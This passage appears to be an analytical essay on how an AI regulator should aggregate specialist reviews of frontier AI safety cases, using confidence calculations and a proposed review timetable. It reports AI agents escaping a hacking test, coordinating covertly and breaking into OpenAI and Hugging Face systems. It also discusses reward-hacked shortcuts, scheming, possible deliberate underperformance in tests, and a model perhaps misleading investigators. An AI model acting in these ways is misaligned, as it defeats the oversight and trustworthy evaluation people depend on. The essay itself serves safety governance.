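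Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise, and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma, which Christian List (2005) illustrates in *Group knowledge and group rationality* with a committee of experts on air pollution.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, weights everyone's opinion equally, and treats every question the same way. A regulator therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions.

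If the regulator had the reviewers vote on the two premises and derived the conclusion from the results, it would approve this release. If they voted only on the conclusion, it would refuse. If it required unanimity on each question, it would reach no judgement on any of them. Since the same three opinions can lead to approval, refusal or no answer, the regulator should choose its procedure before it knows what the reviewers think.

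List's "distributed premise-based procedure" gives up both equal weight and equal treatment. Each group of specialists votes only on its own premise, and the conclusion follows from the groups' answers. If reviewer B judges the safeguards and reviewer C judges the security of the weights, the regulator approves the release, even though both of them would have refused it. Each reviewer's only doubt is about the other's subject, and the regulator is right to ignore those doubts if B and C are experts in their own subjects but not in each other's.

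The result depends heavily on which reviewer assesses which part of the case. If reviewer A judged the safeguards and reviewer B judged the weights, the regulator would refuse. Whoever appoints the specialists can therefore influence the decision without expressing a view on the release.

### When specialists do better than a general vote

Specialists should be right more often about the premise in their own field, but dividing a panel into groups leaves fewer people to judge each premise. The Condorcet jury theorem shows why group size matters. If people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

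List calculates how much more accurate specialists must be to make up for the smaller groups. With 50 people and two premises, if non-specialists are right 60% of the time, specialists need to be right about 64% of the time. With 52 people and four premises, they need to be right about 69% of the time. If non-specialists are right 75% of the time, specialists in the four-premise case need to be right about 91% of the time.

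An AI regulator would have far fewer people. Suppose it has nine reviewers to assess three premises, and a non-specialist is right about any premise 70% of the time. If all nine are non-specialists and vote on every premise, the majority is right about 90% of the time on each premise and 73% of the time on all three. If the nine are instead specialists, with three assigned to each premise, each specialist needs to be right about 81% of the time to match this. If they are right 90% of the time, all three groups reach the correct answer 92% of the time. But if the regulator has only one specialist for each premise, that person has to be right 90% of the time to do as well as the nine non-specialists.

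A vote on the conclusion alone makes it hard to recognise a safe system. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time about each of four premises will correctly accept all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A large panel of such reviewers would reject almost every system, safe or dangerous, which is nearly the same result a regulator would get by rejecting every system without a panel.

*Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, which analyses voting as a game between people with a common interest, is more favourable to voting on the conclusion. It finds that voting on the premises is more efficient for any finite group, but that the advantage is generally marginal when many people express independent opinions. A regulator with a dozen specialists has little reason to rely on this result, because the group is small and its members' opinions may not be independent if several of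 them learned the same methods in the same laboratories.

List's results for specialists also assume that the specialists' errors are independent. At Hunterston B, the fault studies inspector relied on the graphite inspector's conclusion, so a mistake by the graphite inspector could have made both conclusions wrong. The results further assume that the listed premises determine the conclusion. If a premise is missing, the regulator can add specialists until it is almost certain about all the listed ones and still be wrong about the release.

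### Four specialists at 95%

A numerical example helps show why a missing premise matters. Suppose specialists in threat modelling, safeguards, security and organisational capability each accept their part of a safety case with 95% confidence, and the case holds only if all four parts do.

If the parts are independent, the regulator multiplies:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8145, or about 81%

If the specialists' doubts aren't independent, the total doubt depends on how much they overlap. With four specialists who each have a 5% doubt about their part of the case, the total ranges from 5%, if the parts all fail in exactly the same circumstances, to 20%, if no two parts ever fail together. Confidence that the whole case holds is therefore between 80% and 95%.

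*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which is about estimating how far to trust the conclusions of AI agents, gives the general formula. For m parts with confidences p₁ to pₘ, the confidence in the whole lies between

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1) and the smallest p

with zero as the minimum. Here the lower limit is 3.8 − 3 = 0.80. The independent figure of 81% is only about one percentage point above this, so a regulator that wrongly assumed independence would not be much too optimistic.

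The more serious error is to leave something out. All four specialists may have assumed that testing drew out the model's full ability. The threat modeller relied on the test results to decide what an attacker could do with the model, and the safeguards specialist relied on them to decide how strong the protection had to be. If nobody was responsible for this premise, each specialist's 95% really meant "95%, provided the tests were good enough". Suppose someone now examines the tests and is 90% confident that they were. If the case fails whenever the premise is false, and the four parts are otherwise independent, the result is:

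0.90 × 0.8145 = 0.733, or about 73%

Without the assumption of independence, the range is 72% (0.90 × 0.80) to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). The four reports still give 95%, and each may be correct within its own scope. But if independence is assumed, including the premise raises the estimated risk that the case is wrong from 19% to 27%, because leaving it out had the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%.

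The calculation also helps the regulator decide what to work on next. Raising one specialist's confidence from 95% to 99% would increase the total from 73% to 76%, while raising confidence in the tests from 90% to 99% would increase it to 81%. The total cannot exceed 90% until somebody improves the evidence about the tests, however good the four specialists' work is.

A dissent is harder to express this way. If one specialist's confidence falls to 50%, the combined confidence without the extra premise drops to 43%. That number doesn't show whether the specialist found a serious flaw or just hadn't seen enough evidence, which call for different responses. Averaging would be worse, because the mean of 95%, 95%, 95% and 50% is about 84%, and this hides the objection almost completely.

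### Research on confidence in AI safety cases

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this kind of calculation on part of a published safety case template for cyber misuse. The claim is that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Seven components support it: three judgements about evidence and four side-claims, which justify the steps of the argument.

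They first used invented figures, with confidence in the evidence ranging from 60% to 90%. Multiplication gave about 20% for the claim. Their other method, the "sum of doubts", adds up the doubts as in the worst case above, and it gave zero. They then worked backwards and found that to be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. A full safety case has many more components than this. (They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a safe minimum without it.)

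Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster has been right 19 times out of 20, it is reasonable to have 95% confidence in the next forecast. Nobody has a comparable record of judging frontier AI safety cases, so when a specialist reports 95% confidence in one, nobody has been able to check that figure against results.

To make the estimates more reproducible, they suggest using language models in place of experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates. Another team might then get similar numbers, although models with similar training may agree on a wrong answer. Their method for deciding which doubts to investigate first is more convincing. It ranks doubts by how much each one matters, how likely it is to prove justified and how much effort it would take to resolve, so the numbers only need to be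 good enough to compare one doubt with another.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) chose not to give numbers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both very good stealth and an adequate understanding of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them.

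The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence in words rather than numbers, which they considered too subjective, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on those tasks, and weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

They also found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed in the tests. The assumption that it had not is very close to the unowned premise in the example. A second line of argument adds much less if it relies on the same assumption as the first. An argument that needs only one of two abilities to be missing ought to be strong if the doubts about each are independent. A developer that was 90% sure that each ability was missing could then be 99% sure that at least one was (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). But if there were a 10% chance that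 the model had held back in both sets of tests, and the argument failed whenever it had, the figure would fall to 89% (0.9 × 0.99).

The reviewers also challenged how the developer had combined the parts. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. If an ordinary mistake by someone with privileged access can do that much damage, a model may not need exceptional stealth either. A specialist who measured only the model's stealth could do so correctly and still miss this objection, so someone also needs to be responsible for how the parts are combined.

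### What a lead assessor has to understand

The remaining rule is to let a lead assessor decide and give reasons. It is the only one of the four that requires someone to answer an objection on its merits. But it relies on a person who can't be an expert in all nine specialisms, and who may accept a conclusion because the report is well written.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should record how well they understand the safety case. For each part, they would state whether they could reconstruct and defend the argument themselves or were relying on somebody else. Relying on somebody else is acceptable as "warranted deference" if they understand what the part contributes and can explain why they trust the people who produced it.

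They would also record in a register what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A lead assessor may not need to know how a test works inside if its result is reliable. But if the lead doesn't understand an assumption on which the decision depends, the lead should resolve the gap in understanding, give good grounds for relying on someone else, or not decide. In the example, writing "I don't know whether the tests drew out the model's full ability" would have revealed the gap before anyone did the multiplication.

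A safety case can also look coherent because someone has removed the awkward parts. The paper's list of warning signs includes whether dissenting expert views are "represented or smoothed away". At Sizewell C, the project assessment report left out the specialists' red ratings, although it reported the problems behind them. A lead assessor can avoid smoothing away a specialist's objection by quoting it.

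There is still little evidence that the method works. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied it to an imaginary robotics company and to the argument of a book about AI risk, and found that looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve the safety case. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them. A confident lead assessor might fill in the register without noticing what they had misunderstood.

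### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the limits of the test and broke into computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe causes and warning signs that crossed at least six kinds of expertise:

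| Expertise | How it was involved |
|---|---|
| Training and model behaviour | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for taking forbidden shortcuts |
| Capability measurement | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and agents kept trying |
| Multi-agent systems | Agents that were meant to work separately communicated and shared out the work |
| Security | The controls on the test environment did not hold |
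| Safeguards and monitoring | On-call staff received an alert in June but let the test continue |
| Organisational capability | The leaders of the first response in July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May |

The team in May had seen an agent communicating with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after an outage, security staff dealt with the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the wider implications were "not yet understood". These teams each knew about part of the same problem, like the FAA groups that knew different things about MCAS.

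No team owned the premise that the agents worked alone. It mattered to the people measuring ability, because a score is misleading if agents share answers, and to the security staff, because hundreds of cooperating agents can find weaknesses that one would miss. If OpenAI had written down this premise and named an owner, the team that made the May observation would have known whom to tell. A veto would have helped only if that team had known the problem was important enough to use one. In a vote, the other teams would probably have chosen to continue.

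METR and OpenAI also divided the investigation by subject. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They mostly examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. OpenAI investigated those subjects itself, with outside advisers including CrowdStrike. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

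This was a reasonable way to get some independent facts quickly, but it left no independent investigator to connect the training to the security failure. METR also had to use AI to analyse about 1,300 very long records. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of those involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture.

OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the incident was for internal research only, so a review just before release would never have covered it. ONR can set a hold point before any dangerous stage of a project, and an AI regulator would need a similar hold point before a developer tests a very capable model with its safeguards reduced.

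### Thirty days or three months

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US officials to set up a voluntary framework for examining advanced models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

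The earlier figure would have matched the three months that ONR typically tells nuclear operators to allow, but the two periods aren't equivalent. ONR's is only a planning figure, and a hold point can keep the operator waiting if the case is inadequate. Access under the American framework is voluntary and has a maximum length. American officials also get a model to examine, while ONR gets a written argument that the operator's own safety committee has already reviewed. If a developer shares its model with trusted partners first, though, the public release may come later than day 30, and officials could use that time too.

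The DeepMind review gives some idea of what is possible in a month. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about 13 days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so doing the same work full time would leave eight for the developer's answers, any second round and the decision. But the team reviewed only one kind of risk, ran no tests of its own and had little contact with the developer. The earlier staffing estimate allowed four weeks for each assessment, which would leave just one working day to combine the findings.

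Investigating something unexpected takes longer. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like July's could take weeks or months. METR's visit was meant to last two days but lasted six because the first sets of data were incomplete.

A regulator with 30 days therefore can't wait for all the specialist reports before it starts combining them. It also needs to do some of the work before it receives the model. ONR meets operators well before they make a formal request and expects them to plan their submissions so that its assessment delays the project as little as possible. An AI developer could likewise submit its threat models, security arrangements and governance documents early, because these change less between models than test results do.

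### A proposed sequence for an AI regulator

No regulator has tried the sequence proposed below. It combines a lead assessor's decision with a temporary veto and uses numbers only to find weak points. Days are working days after the regulator receives the model.

1. Before day 1, the lead assessor lists everything that has to be true for the safety case to hold, including the steps that connect the parts. Each item gets one named owner. If several specialists rely on the same item, a second person also checks it.
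2. On days 1 and 2, each specialist writes down what evidence a good case should contain and what he or she is assuming from other disciplines. The lead compares the lists and assigns any assumption that has no owner.
3. From day 3 to day 12, the specialists assess their parts and send questions to the developer. Anyone who sees something that contradicts an item on the list tells its owner the same day, even if it lies outside his or her own field.
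4. On day 13, the specialists submit provisional conclusions before they discuss them, as the consultees do in ONR's enhanced decision process. They then meet, and the owners confirm in writing the assumptions that others have relied on.
5. From day 14 to day 18, the developer answers the main objections and the specialists revise their conclusions.
6. On days 19 and 20, the lead writes a recommendation with reasons. Any specialist who still objects writes that part of the report.
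7. On day 21, an official who has not worked with the developer makes the decision.

If a specialist objects to a point that the whole case depends on, the decision should wait until the lead has answered in writing and a senior official from outside the assessment has ruled on the objection. The official would have to rule within a day or two, much faster than under ONR's procedure for differences of opinion. The specialist could delay a release but not block it indefinitely, which limits the harm a mistaken objection could do.

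If the lead wants to approve the release on a basis the specialists did not assess, the lead should send the case back to them. The FDA changed its basis for approving aducanumab without returning to its outside advisers. The regulator should also reopen the list whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards, to avoid repeating the FAA's mistake with MCAS.

Under this timetable, if the specialists find a serious problem on day 12, the developer has only about a week to fix it. The regulator should then be able to extend the review or allow only a limited release, for example to a small number of vetted users. The American framework is voluntary, so officials could not insist on either, but they could still tell the developer which questions remained open.

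In the example, all four specialists would have written on day 2 that they were assuming the tests had drawn out the model's full ability. The lead would have given that assumption to the capability measurement specialist, with an interpretability specialist as the second person. If the two could not get beyond 90% confidence by day 18, the lead would have to explain why a case with about a one in four chance of being wrong is good enough for the release the developer wants.
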